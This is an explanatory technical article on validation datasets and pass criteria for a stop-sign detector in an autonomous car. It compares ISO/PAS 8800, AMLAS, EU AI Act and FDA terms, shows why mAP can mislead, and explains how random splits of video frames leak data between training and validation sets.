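# Using a Validation Dataset to Judge Whether a Trained AI Component Can Meet Its Safety Requirements

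## What the evaluation decides and which datasets it uses

A self-driving car needs a detector to find stop signs. Developers typically train this detector on thousands of labelled photographs instead of programming it rule by rule. A validation dataset is a separate set of labelled photographs that the developers keep out of training. They run each trained detector on it and use the results to judge whether the detector will probably meet its safety requirements, and therefore whether it is worth sending to an independent test. Developers of medical devices and aircraft systems face the same decision, using scans or runway images.

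Two publications follow a stop-sign detector from the first safety analysis to testing. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, uses the detector to illustrate an international specification for AI in road vehicles. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same detector to explain a method from the University of York.

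### The detector and the car around it

In Hawkins's car, a video camera sends frames to a pre-processing step that evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. This step may also reject a frame, for instance because the light is too low or the camera has dead pixels, and the car can then fall back to a safe state. The detector draws a box round each object it finds in the remaining frames and adds a label such as "stop sign". Its output goes into a database of nearby objects, along with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses that database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

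The detector is the AI component, a part that contains a trained model and belongs to a larger system. That larger system, here the car's driving platform, is the encompassing system. Harm comes from what the car does, and an error in the component may or may not lead to it. If the detector misses a sign in one frame and finds it in the next, the car still stops. But a correct label can be dangerous if the detector gets the sign's position wrong. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway. A car that places it on the main carriageway may brake abruptly in fast traffic.

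Engineers therefore begin with the car. They work out what could go wrong on the road and how much of it they can accept, and then decide what each component has to achieve. A requirement that this analysis assigns to the AI component is an allocated safety requirement. The stop-sign detector has three:

- It must find stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
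- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Engineers derive such figures from things like frame rate, braking distance and the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that they consider tolerable. The figures are specific to this car. A car that also carried a reliable map of stop signs might tolerate a weaker detector, and a faster car might need to detect signs from further away. Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim about a learned component, however well the component scores, only makes sense for a particular system, a particular role in that system and a particular environment.

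The evaluation accounts for the environment through the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate, such as road types, weather and lighting. For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins lists rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden, each with a range of levels. He requires the detector to perform adequately across all those ranges. A detector that did very well on clear days but badly in moderate fog would not meet this requirement, even if clear days were so common that its average performance was good.

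### What training does, and why a training score misleads

Developers train most such detectors with supervised learning. They collect a training dataset of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is the correct answer for it. They assume that some unknown function f gives the correct answer for every image, and look for a function h that comes close to f.

The function h contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. A loss function measures how far an answer from h is from the correct one, and parameter learning means adjusting the parameters, in many small steps, to bring down the average loss over the training dataset:

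L(h) = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The engineers want h to generalise, which means that it also works on images that played no part in the training. A low value of L(h) does not guarantee this. For example, a "model" that simply stores the training dataset would return the stored answer for any frame in that dataset and "no sign" for any other frame. Its training loss would be exactly zero, but it would miss every stop sign it met on the road. Storing more images would not solve the problem, because a high-definition frame consists of about 6.2 million colour values (1920 × 1080 pixels, three values each), so a car will practically never record the same frame twice.

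Real networks seldom memorise to that degree, but they can do so partially. This is called overfitting, and it means the model learns peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. If most of the stop signs in the training photographs stood in front of brick walls, a model could come to depend on the bricks. Its training score would not reveal the problem, because relying on bricks works for most of those photographs. The opposite failure, underfitting, is easier to notice because a model that is too simple, or was trained too briefly, does badly even on its training examples.

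Overfitting tends to show up as a gap between a model's error rates on the training data and on separate data. In an invented example, a detector misses 3% of the signs in the training photographs and 5% of those in a separate set after 20 passes through the training data. After 60 passes, it misses only 0.5% of the training signs but 8% of the others. A developer who saw only the training figures would keep the later version, and would need the separate set to discover that it is worse.

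### Why developers need a second dataset, and then a third

The separate set is the validation dataset. The average loss on it is a fair estimate of the loss on new images if the developers did not use the validation images to develop the model, and if those images resemble the ones the car will encounter.

The first condition depends on how the developers collect and divide their data. They have good reason to break the second, and they do so almost immediately. In the invented example, they used the validation dataset to decide when to stop training. They will also use it to pick settings that parameter learning does not adjust, such as the size of the network or of each learning step; to set the operating threshold, which is the confidence score above which the component reports a detection; and to choose between candidate models, of which there may be dozens. Each of these choices slightly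 favours a model that happens to suit this particular set of images.

The damage is usually much milder than with the training dataset, since nobody fits millions of parameters to the validation images, but it grows with the number of candidates. The candidate with the best score tends to owe part of its score to luck, so the score tends to overstate how well it does on new cases.

For this reason there is also a test dataset, which the developers cannot see until they have settled on a candidate. They train models on the training dataset and judge them on the validation dataset against pass criteria (a metric, a threshold, the conditions in which it applies and a level of confidence). They adjust, retrain or discard models as they see fit, then hand over one model for independent evaluators to measure on the test dataset.

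The test dataset's independence is easily lost. Suppose the chosen detector fails the final test, and the developers look through the images it got wrong and retrain it until it gets them right. They have now used the test dataset as they used the validation dataset, so a pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence that the detector meets its safety requirements. For an independent result, they would need new test data, which may be expensive to collect. A large part of the validation step's purpose is to avoid that expense by rejecting weak candidates before the final test.

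Passing the validation step therefore means that a detector is likely to meet the requirements and worth testing, not that it has been shown to meet them. This weaker verdict is enough because mistakes at this step have limited consequences. If the developers wrongly pass a detector, they waste a test and perhaps a test dataset, but the bad detector does not reach the road as long as the later steps work. If they wrongly fail one, they lose a good model and some time. For the same reason, it seems reasonable to let the developers judge their own work at this step, but it would not be reasonable to let them later cite the same score as proof that the detector is safe.

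### The rule in ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has written this sequence into a specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a chip that fails. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a sign in fog. Hawkins's example concentrates on errors of this second kind.

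Under the rule about datasets, as Hawkins reproduces it, components that are AI models, or contain them, "shall be trained using the training dataset and evaluated using the validation dataset". The rule is one of the requirements for the design phase, along with those on choosing a suitable AI technology and a suitable architecture. Hawkins lists an architecture, a development process and an implemented component as the outputs of that phase, but not a report that the component meets its safety requirements.

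That report comes from verification, in which the developers must provide evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements, and grounds for confidence that it does nothing unintended. They must test each component that can run alone, then the whole AI system. Every test case for a component needs criteria for passing and failing. The test cases should come from recognised techniques, such as analysing the requirements, testing values at the edge of a permitted range, and guessing from experience where errors will occur.

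Safety validation is a separate, later activity in which the developers confirm that the AI system still fulfils its allocated safety requirements once it is part of the encompassing system. For the stop-sign detector, that system is the actual car, with its own camera mounting, processor and brakes.

ISO sets evaluation during design, verification, and safety validation as separate requirements, so a good score on the validation dataset satisfies only the first. Verification is still needed to show that the component meets its requirements, and safety validation is needed to show that it does so in the car.

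Hawkins's example helps explain why the later steps might reach a different answer. People from outside the development team assemble his verification dataset. They add images from the extremes of each permitted range, and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the detector falls below its required score. In the plot for the chosen model, this happens at a haze level of 0.5 (Paterson and colleagues describe their version of this plot as illustrative). The model had already passed the developers' own checks, but those checks could not settle whether a limit of 0.5 is acceptable, because that depends on how much fog the car will meet.

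"Validation" has several meanings, so an engineer who reports that "validation is complete" could mean any of them. ISO has one clause on "dataset validation" and another on "AI system safety validation", and neither is about measuring a model on a validation dataset. Dataset validation means checking the data. In Hawkins's example, the photographs come from German roads but the car will drive on British ones, so the team has to find and remove signs that do not exist in Britain. Hawkins also speaks of validating a requirement. An ML safety requirement restates an allocated requirement as something measurable on a model's outputs, and validating it means checking that it still captures the allocated requirement's purpose.

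### The same datasets under other names

The York method is called AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Its product is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to operate in a given context. It is mainly for components that developers train by supervised learning before deployment, such as image classifiers, and Paterson and colleagues set large language models aside. AMLAS has six stages:

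1. Safety assurance scoping: the engineers describe the component, the system and the environment, and identify the allocated safety requirements.
2. Requirements: they restate these as ML safety requirements on performance and robustness.
3. Data management: they specify what the data must be like, then collect and check it.
4. Model learning: the developers create candidate models, test them and select one.
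5. Model verification: the selected model faces data that had no part in its development.
6. Model deployment: the engineers check that the requirements still hold once the model is inside the real system.

If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, the team may return to earlier stages to revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

In the third stage, the team produces three sets of data. The developers use development data, which typically includes a training dataset and a validation dataset, to create the model. They use internal test data to assess models they think might be fit for release. They do not see the verification data until they have declared a model fit for release, and it must be collected and managed independently of them.

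Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines training, validation and testing data by their purpose. Training data is for fitting the parameters that a system learns. Validation data is for evaluating the trained system and tuning the settings it does not learn, among other things to prevent underfitting and overfitting. Testing data is for evaluating the system independently before it goes on the market. The Act allows developers to take the validation dataset from the training dataset, using either a fixed or a variable split.

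The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses "validation" in an older engineering sense, to mean confirming with objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. This is close to what ISO calls safety validation. FDA prefers the term "tuning data" for the data developers use to adjust and compare models. A manufacturer that told FDA it had "validated" a model, meaning only that it had measured the model on a validation dataset, would be claiming much more than it intended.

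| Scheme | Training dataset | Validation dataset | Test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Training dataset | Validation dataset | Data for verifying the component |
| AMLAS | Training part of the development data | Validation part of the development data, plus internal test data | Verification data |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Training data | Validation data | Testing data |
| FDA usage | Training data | Tuning data | Test data |

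The AMLAS row does not fit the columns neatly, because the name "internal test data" suggests the right column, with the test dataset, but its use mostly places it in the middle. In Hawkins's example, the developers train many candidates, run them all on the internal test data to see which satisfy the ML safety requirements, and choose the passing candidate with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. The ISO rule assigns this judging and comparing of candidates to the validation dataset. Hawkins is illustrating ISO/PAS 8800, but he names his three datasets in the AMLAS way and has no separate heading for a validation dataset.

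One advantage of the AMLAS arrangement is that developers can tune as much as they like on the validation part of their development data and still have a fairly fresh set, the internal test data, on which to compare the final candidates. A team with a single validation dataset does both jobs on the same images and gets a more flattering score. The disadvantage is that the same photographs must be divided into four sets, so each is smaller. The internal test data also soon stops being fresh. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to do further rounds of training in response to its results where necessary, and after several rounds with many candidates in each, a score on it should be treated with about as much caution as any other validation score.

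So a dataset's name is a poor guide to how much to trust a score on it. A better guide is whether anyone changed or chose the model after seeing results on that data. If they did, the data served as a validation dataset, whatever its label.

### Where the documents stood in late 2026

None of these vocabularies is quite settled. AMLAS is a published, voluntary method with no legal force. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 and remains in force, but it is a "publicly available specification", which is less established than a full International Standard, and ISO lists it as due for revision. A series will replace it. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms for the other parts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the general requirements and the safety lifecycle. Both were only newly registered projects on 7 October 2026, so the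 finished texts are probably years off. Work on a separate report with worked automotive examples, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), began in June. A team that writes "validation dataset" into its safety plan today would do well to define the term there, because Part 1 could change the dataset definitions.

As of early December 2026, aviation had no finished standard for learned components. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and a presentation that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target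 of 31 December 2026. The supporting material and use cases are due in mid-2027.

FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was also still a draft in the autumn. FDA issued it for comment in January 2025 and put the final version on the B-list of its fiscal 2026 agenda, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it had become one of the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months. The draft is easy to confuse with FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has a very similar full title but concerns plans for changing a device's AI after approval. That guidance is already final, and its current version dates from August 2025.

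The definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act are already law, but the duties that apply them to high-risk systems, including rules on the quality of training, validation and testing data, are not yet binding. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, they will affect a stop-sign detector only indirectly, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws.

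## Turning the allocated requirement into pass criteria

Running a candidate model on the validation dataset produces a list of boxes, labels and confidence scores. To turn that list into a pass or a fail, someone has to decide what counts as a detection, how to add up detections and how high the total must be. A poor choice on any of these, such as the one in the stop-sign example, can let a model pass even though it violates the safety requirement.

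### From misses per 1,000 miles to a share of frames

Hawkins begins with the car's safety analysis, which sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but he gives no figure. Paterson and colleagues suggest that engineers could find one by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a more formal method for underwater and ground robots in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, draw a fault tree showing which combinations of component failures lead to each, and work back from a tolerable probability of harm to a limit for each component. They weight the component's failures by how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues concede that nobody has a definitive method for setting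 such numbers yet.

The next step is a division. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles and meets 200 of them over that distance. It may then miss 1 sign in 200, or 0.5%. (Both figures are invented.)

The limit per sign must be converted into a limit per frame, because the detector gets many chances at each sign. At 50 km/h a car takes just under six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera that records ten frames a second would give the detector about 58 attempts. The system architect works out how many successful frames the decision component needs before it acts, and uses the car's top speed and worst braking performance to calculate how far away the sign must still be. Hawkins uses this analysis to derive SR1, the first of the three allocated requirements (95% of frames within 80 metres).

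SR2 limits false detections, but its wording in the BSI text is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must have a probability above 99% of not reporting a sign. But a developer could read the sentence as banning only false detections with a confidence score above 99%, which would allow any number of less confident ones. Read most literally, it would even allow false detections in 98% of frames without a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues state the requirement clearly, as a probability of false detection below 1% in each frame.

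SR3 limits position errors to 1.2 metres but gives no percentage, so on a strict reading a single sign placed with an error of 1.3 metres would be a failure. It seems more sensible to use SR3 to define the "correct location" in SR1, so that a frame counts as a success only if the detector finds the sign and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins then translates all three into ML safety requirements. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. MLR2 requires the same minimum across the ranges of weather, light and sign condition that he lists for the ODD.

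### How average precision works

Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right. Recall is the share of the real signs that it finds.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections (true positives), FP is the number of reports that don't match a real sign (false positives), and FN is the number of missed signs (false negatives). If a detector makes 96 reports on images containing 100 signs, and 90 of those reports are correct, its precision is 94% and its recall is 90%.

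A report counts as correct only if its box is close enough to the box that a human labeller drew. Developers usually measure closeness by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are 40 pixels square and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6. That is a correct detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.75 the same box is a false positive and the sign counts as missed.

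Precision and recall both depend on the operating threshold. As developers lower it, the detector reports more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. They can plot precision against recall for every possible threshold, and average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫ precision(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1

Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over all the object classes the detector handles. If stop signs are the only class, mAP is the same as AP, unless the developers also average over several IoU thresholds. The COCO image benchmark averages over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, according to *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024). Hawkins does not give an IoU threshold for his 0.90. A detector could reach 0.90 with fairly loose boxes at a threshold of 0.5, but it would be far harder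 to reach under the COCO convention.

### A detector that passes MLR1 and breaks SR1

Consider a validation dataset of 1,000 frames, each with one stop sign. A detector finds 900 of the signs without a single false alarm. For the other 100 it never produces a box, however low the developers set the operating threshold. Its precision is 1 for every recall up to 0.90 and 0 beyond that, so the area under the curve is:

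AP = (1 × 0.90) + (0 × 0.10) = 0.90

The detector passes MLR1. But it misses 10% of the frames, and SR1 allows it to miss only 5%.

Precision can never exceed 1, so an AP of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector can reach a recall of 90% at some threshold. Even raising the requirement to 0.95 would not be enough, because the car uses one operating threshold and AP covers all of them. Setting a high threshold to suppress false alarms might reduce recall on the road to 85% without changing the AP.

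This weakness of AP is well known. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) presents three hypothetical detectors with the same AP of 0.5. One finds only half the objects but makes no false reports, while another finds many more objects at a much lower precision. A follow-up, *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020), argues that an AP score gives no insight into the rate of false positives, the rate of misses or the error in position, which are the three quantities that SR1, SR2 and SR3 limit.

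AP is no better a stand-in for SR2, because precision depends on how many empty frames the dataset contains. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 95% of frames that contain one and reports a false sign in 1% of frames that don't. On 5,000 frames of each kind, it makes 4,750 correct reports and 50 false ones, for a precision of 99%. On a more realistic drive, with 100 sign frames and 9,900 empty ones, the same detector makes 95 correct reports and 99 false ones, for a precision of 49%. A team could therefore raise its AP considerably by removing empty frames, or lower it by adding them, without changing the detector.

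IoU represents SR3 worst, because IoU compares boxes in an image and SR3 limits error in metres on the road. Suppose a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide and the car estimates its distance from its apparent size. If the detector draws a box 10% too small in each direction around a sign 60 metres away, the IoU is 0.81, but the car will overestimate the distance by 6.7 metres. Keeping the distance error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.96 at 60 metres, but only about 0.80 at 10 metres. A box shifted sideways by the full width of the sign has an IoU of zero, yet it satisfies SR3 because it is only 0.75 metres out. No single IoU threshold can therefore represent the 1.2-metre limit.

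Hawkins writes that it is necessary to justify that the chosen mAP threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, and that using a composite metric requires understanding how its parts combine. For SR3, he proposes calculating distances from the video images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement. This seems to be the wrong way round. To rely on MLR1, the team would have to show that any detector that breaks SR3 also fails MLR1. Otherwise a detector could misplace signs by several metres and still pass.

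The University of York's own guidance also gives reasons not to rely on a single score. In an earlier version of the AMLAS method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) state that ML safety requirements must concern the specific outputs identified by the safety analysis, and "not just generic performance measures". They warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. They also note that errors differ in their effects, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. Paterson and colleagues likewise say that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold. Both stop-sign documents use the 0.90 to illustrate a process, and neither recommends it for a real car.

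The simplest fix is to drop the composite and measure the three requirements directly, at the operating threshold the car will use. This means reporting the share of sign frames with a correct detection, the share of empty frames with a false detection, and the error in metres. Developers can still use mAP to follow training progress, where a rough overall score is convenient and a misleading one does little harm.

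MLR2 also needs to be more precise. "Over the features and ranges" could refer to each level of each condition separately, to each of the more than a thousand combinations of levels, or to one average over a dataset that contains them all. The average is the easiest to pass, and only it would let good results on clear days make up for bad ones in fog. The levels also need physical definitions that labellers can check, such as visibility between 100 and 200 metres, because two labellers may disagree about whether a photograph shows "medium" fog.

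### Why a frame score does not settle how many signs the car misses

Even if a detector meets SR1 exactly, the share of signs the car misses can vary greatly. The safety analysis began with missed signs, and a missed sign is a failure over a whole encounter (one approach to one sign).

Suppose the decision component looks at five frames and acts if the detector finds the sign in at least three of them. If each frame succeeds independently with a probability of 95%, the car misses the sign only when three, four or five frames fail:

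P(miss) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12% of signs, below the assumed limit of 0.5%. An engineer who trusted this calculation could have settled for a frame score of 92%.

Now suppose the failures are concentrated on certain signs instead of spread out at random. The detector finds 95% of signs in every frame where they appear and never finds the other 5%, perhaps because they are faded or stand in front of a red shopfront. If every approach has the same number of frames, the frame score is still 95%, but the car now misses 5% of signs, ten times the limit.

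| Pattern of failures (frame score 95% in each case) | Signs missed | Misses per 1,000 miles, at 200 signs | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame fails independently | 0.12% | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.4% of signs never seen, other frames independent | 0.49% | 1.0 | Just |
| 5% of signs never seen | 5% | 10 | No |

The middle row shows that the limit allows for only about one sign in 250 that the detector misses in every frame. More frames would help with random failures, but not with signs that are missed every time.

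Whether SR1 rules out the worst case depends on how one reads it. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, as Paterson and colleagues' wording "any stop sign" suggests, a detector that never sees some signs fails. The same detector passes if the 95% applies to all frames pooled together. Pooling also gives less weight to faster approaches, which are more dangerous, because a car approaching a sign at 50 km/h records a fifth as many frames as one approaching at 10 km/h.

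False alarms have the same problem. At ten frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% means about 360 false frames in an hour of driving on empty road. If the false detections are independent and the decision component examines frames in separate groups of five, three or more will fall into the same group only about once in 14 hours. But if they come in runs of 30, because the detector mistakes particular advertising boards for stop signs, the car could brake unnecessarily 12 times an hour.

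Some experimental evidence supports counting this way. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, and varied how often the car detected that vehicle and how long each gap in detection lasted. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but raising it further did not help. The length of the gaps had a much greater effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

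Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked through the step from frames to encounters for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their detector uses lidar, a laser scanner, and feeds a tracker that keeps an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physics and simulation, they found that at the car's top speed of 40 km/h, losing braking for another five frames could cause a crash. They therefore treated 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in an approach, as dangerous.

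On the KITTI dataset of German street scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The crowded rate became the higher one only because there were just 67 crowded frames. Assuming independent frames, the probability of at least 14 misses was about 0.001% in ordinary scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones, or roughly 1 in 10,000 approaches overall. With one such approach assumed every 500 metres, the bound is one crash per 5,000 kilometres. This is an upper limit, partly because every sequence with 14 misses is treated as a crash. No carmaker would accept it as a crash rate, but it is useful because a safety engineer can compare it with a target.

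However, this upper limit does not cover every case. Salay and colleagues admit that independence fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in all later frames too. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of that kind, these cars would produce ten times as many dangerous approaches as the bound allows.

Skipping the calculation can make the risk look lower than it is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the stopped-car case for a camera detector and makes the apparently cautious assumption that every missed car leads to a crash. But it then uses the miss rate for a single frame, about 23%, as the rate for a whole approach. With 23% as the single-frame rate, the formula of Salay and colleagues gives a probability of about 40% for at least 14 misses in 55 frames, which is higher than the 23%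 the paper uses for the approach.

### Metrics tied to consequences

Counting encounters still treats all detected signs alike, although detecting a sign at 20 metres is much less useful than detecting it at 80. Several groups have therefore proposed metrics that weight each error by its possible consequences.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into the braking or steering it would demand. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object is stationary, the required deceleration is:

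a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. The formula does not depend on the class of object, so it also works for a stop sign, although they report results only for cars and trucks. At 50 km/h, a car needs to brake at 1.3 m/s² if it first detects the sign at 80 metres, 2.7 m/s² at 40 metres and 6.1 m/s² at 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues regard braking up to about 2 m/s² as comfortable and above 6 m/s² as emergency braking. For false detections, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for an object that is not there, so a false detection that lasts many seconds counts for more than a brief one.

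In tests of three detection systems on two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. Most of the mistakes in a plain error count would therefore have little effect on the car.

Other proposals define consequence differently. *EPSM* (2025) combines how close a collision is with how severe it would be. It measures closeness partly by time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that significantly affect the car's planned motion. It measures position errors at an object's corners instead of its centre, because the corners determine how much clearance the car has.

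In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that such metrics are worth using. Their metric gives a predicted box a higher score for covering the whole object as seen from the car and for being no further away than the object. They report an earlier study in which they compared detection metrics with the collision rate of a simulated car. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that includes their metric. They also retrained a driving model to focus more on the near side of objects. The collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also dropped slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team selecting models by the standard score would have kept the one with more collisions.

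A high correlation shows that models with better scores tend to crash less in a particular simulator, but an engineer would still need to know what score is good enough for a particular car.

The more serious objection is that these metrics depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. In the stopped-car calculation, suppose a software update made the tracker drop a car after four missed frames instead of nine. Nine misses would then be enough for a crash, and the bound for ordinary scenes would rise from 0.001% to about 1% without any change to the detector. Kaul and colleagues' results are similarly sensitive to how collisions are predicted. They first used a broad test of whether two vehicles could collide, which ignores lanes, and it marked 12,446 missed objects on one dataset as relevant. A narrower test, which projects a single path for each vehicle, left 303. Under the broad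 test, about 90% of the missed cars with critical scores were not in the car's path. They conclude that their metrics are suitable for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but not for certifying safety.

This is a good reason to handle consequence metrics with care, but not to go back to mAP. SR1's 80 metres and 95% already come from assumptions about speed, braking and the decision component. A plain frame score leaves those assumptions in place but hides them. It seems best to write them into the criterion, use a simple consequence such as the distance at which the car must have detected the sign, and report the unweighted counts alongside. The team can then see which criteria it has to recalculate if the brakes or the tracker change.

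### A complete pass criterion

Many small choices remain after a team has picked its metric. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists several that are easy to overlook. A team must decide whether one missed frame in an otherwise continuous detection counts as an error, and how long a match between a detection and a real object lasts. It must also decide whether to compare a detection with the scene when the camera recorded the frame or when the result came out. Using the recording time is simpler but hides computation delay, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

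The team should make these choices before anyone sees the results. A detector might find the sign in 94.2% of frames, just short of SR1. Someone might then point out that signs under 15 pixels wide are hardly legible, and that excluding them raises the score to 95.6%. That exclusion may be reasonable, but so are dozens of others, and a team that looks for one after a narrow failure will usually find one that lets the detector pass.

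The table sets out a criterion for missed signs, with invented values where the BSI example has none.

| Item to fix | Entry for missed stop signs |
|---|---|
| Requirement it serves | The car misses no more than 0.5% of stop signs |
| Unit of counting | One approach to one sign, however many frames it yields |
| Correct detection in a frame | Label "stop sign", placed within 1.2 metres of the true position when the result comes out |
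| Success in an approach | Correct detections in three of five consecutive frames, before the car is within 55 metres |
| Operating threshold | 0.40 in all conditions |
| Exclusions | None for small, faded or partly hidden signs; separate report on frames that pre-processing rejects |
| Metric and limit | Missed approaches divided by all approaches, at most 0.5% |
| Conditions | The expected mix of driving, and separately each listed level of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obscuration |
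| Confidence | The upper 95% confidence limit, and not just the measured rate, must be within 0.5%, which determines how many approaches the team needs |
| Assumptions about the car | Speed up to 50 km/h, ten frames a second, 0.3 seconds to react, braking at 2 m/s², current version of the tracker |
| Data and date | Named version of the validation dataset; date of approval, before the first candidate runs on it |

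The 55 metres follow from the assumptions about the car. At 50 km/h it travels about 4 metres before it reacts and another 48 while braking gently, which leaves a small margin.

SR1 and SR2 need their own entries because they are allocated requirements, whatever the encounter count shows. The SR1 entry would require a correct detection in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres and state whether this applies to each sign or to all frames together. The SR2 entry would allow a false sign in fewer than 1% of empty frames and limit how many times per 1,000 miles the car may brake for a nonexistent sign. A candidate has to pass every entry, so a very low false-alarm rate cannot make up for too many missed signs.

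If the team later finds a real mistake in a criterion, it can correct the mistake, but it should keep the old version, record the reason for the change and report the candidate's result under both versions.

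## Dividing the data so that the validation result means something

Meeting a limit of 0.5% missed approaches means little if the stop signs in the validation images also appeared in the training images. Whether they did depends on how the developers divide their images. When the images come from video, shuffling them all and setting some aside at random is usually the wrong way to divide them.

### What a random split does to video frames

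In his stop-sign example, Hawkins starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes of traffic sign, and sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. He does not name the dataset, but it appears to be the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection from a 2011 competition. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) as 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes.

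The images come from about ten hours of video. The car recorded roughly 5 to 250 images of each sign as it drove past. Stallkamp and colleagues dropped signs with fewer than 30 images and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. The benchmark shows only about 1,700 physical signs.

Suppose developers set aside 20% of these images at random within each class. On average, 6 of a sign's 30 images go into the set-aside data and 24 into the training dataset. The probability that all 30 go into the training dataset is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, so all but about two of the 1,700 signs will appear in both datasets. For each set-aside image, the training dataset will contain an average of 23 images of the same sign, with the same dents and in front of the same hedge, some taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. Even a model that only stored its training images could score well by returning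 the label of the closest match. This problem is called leakage, which means that the two datasets share information that makes a model look better than it is on new cases.

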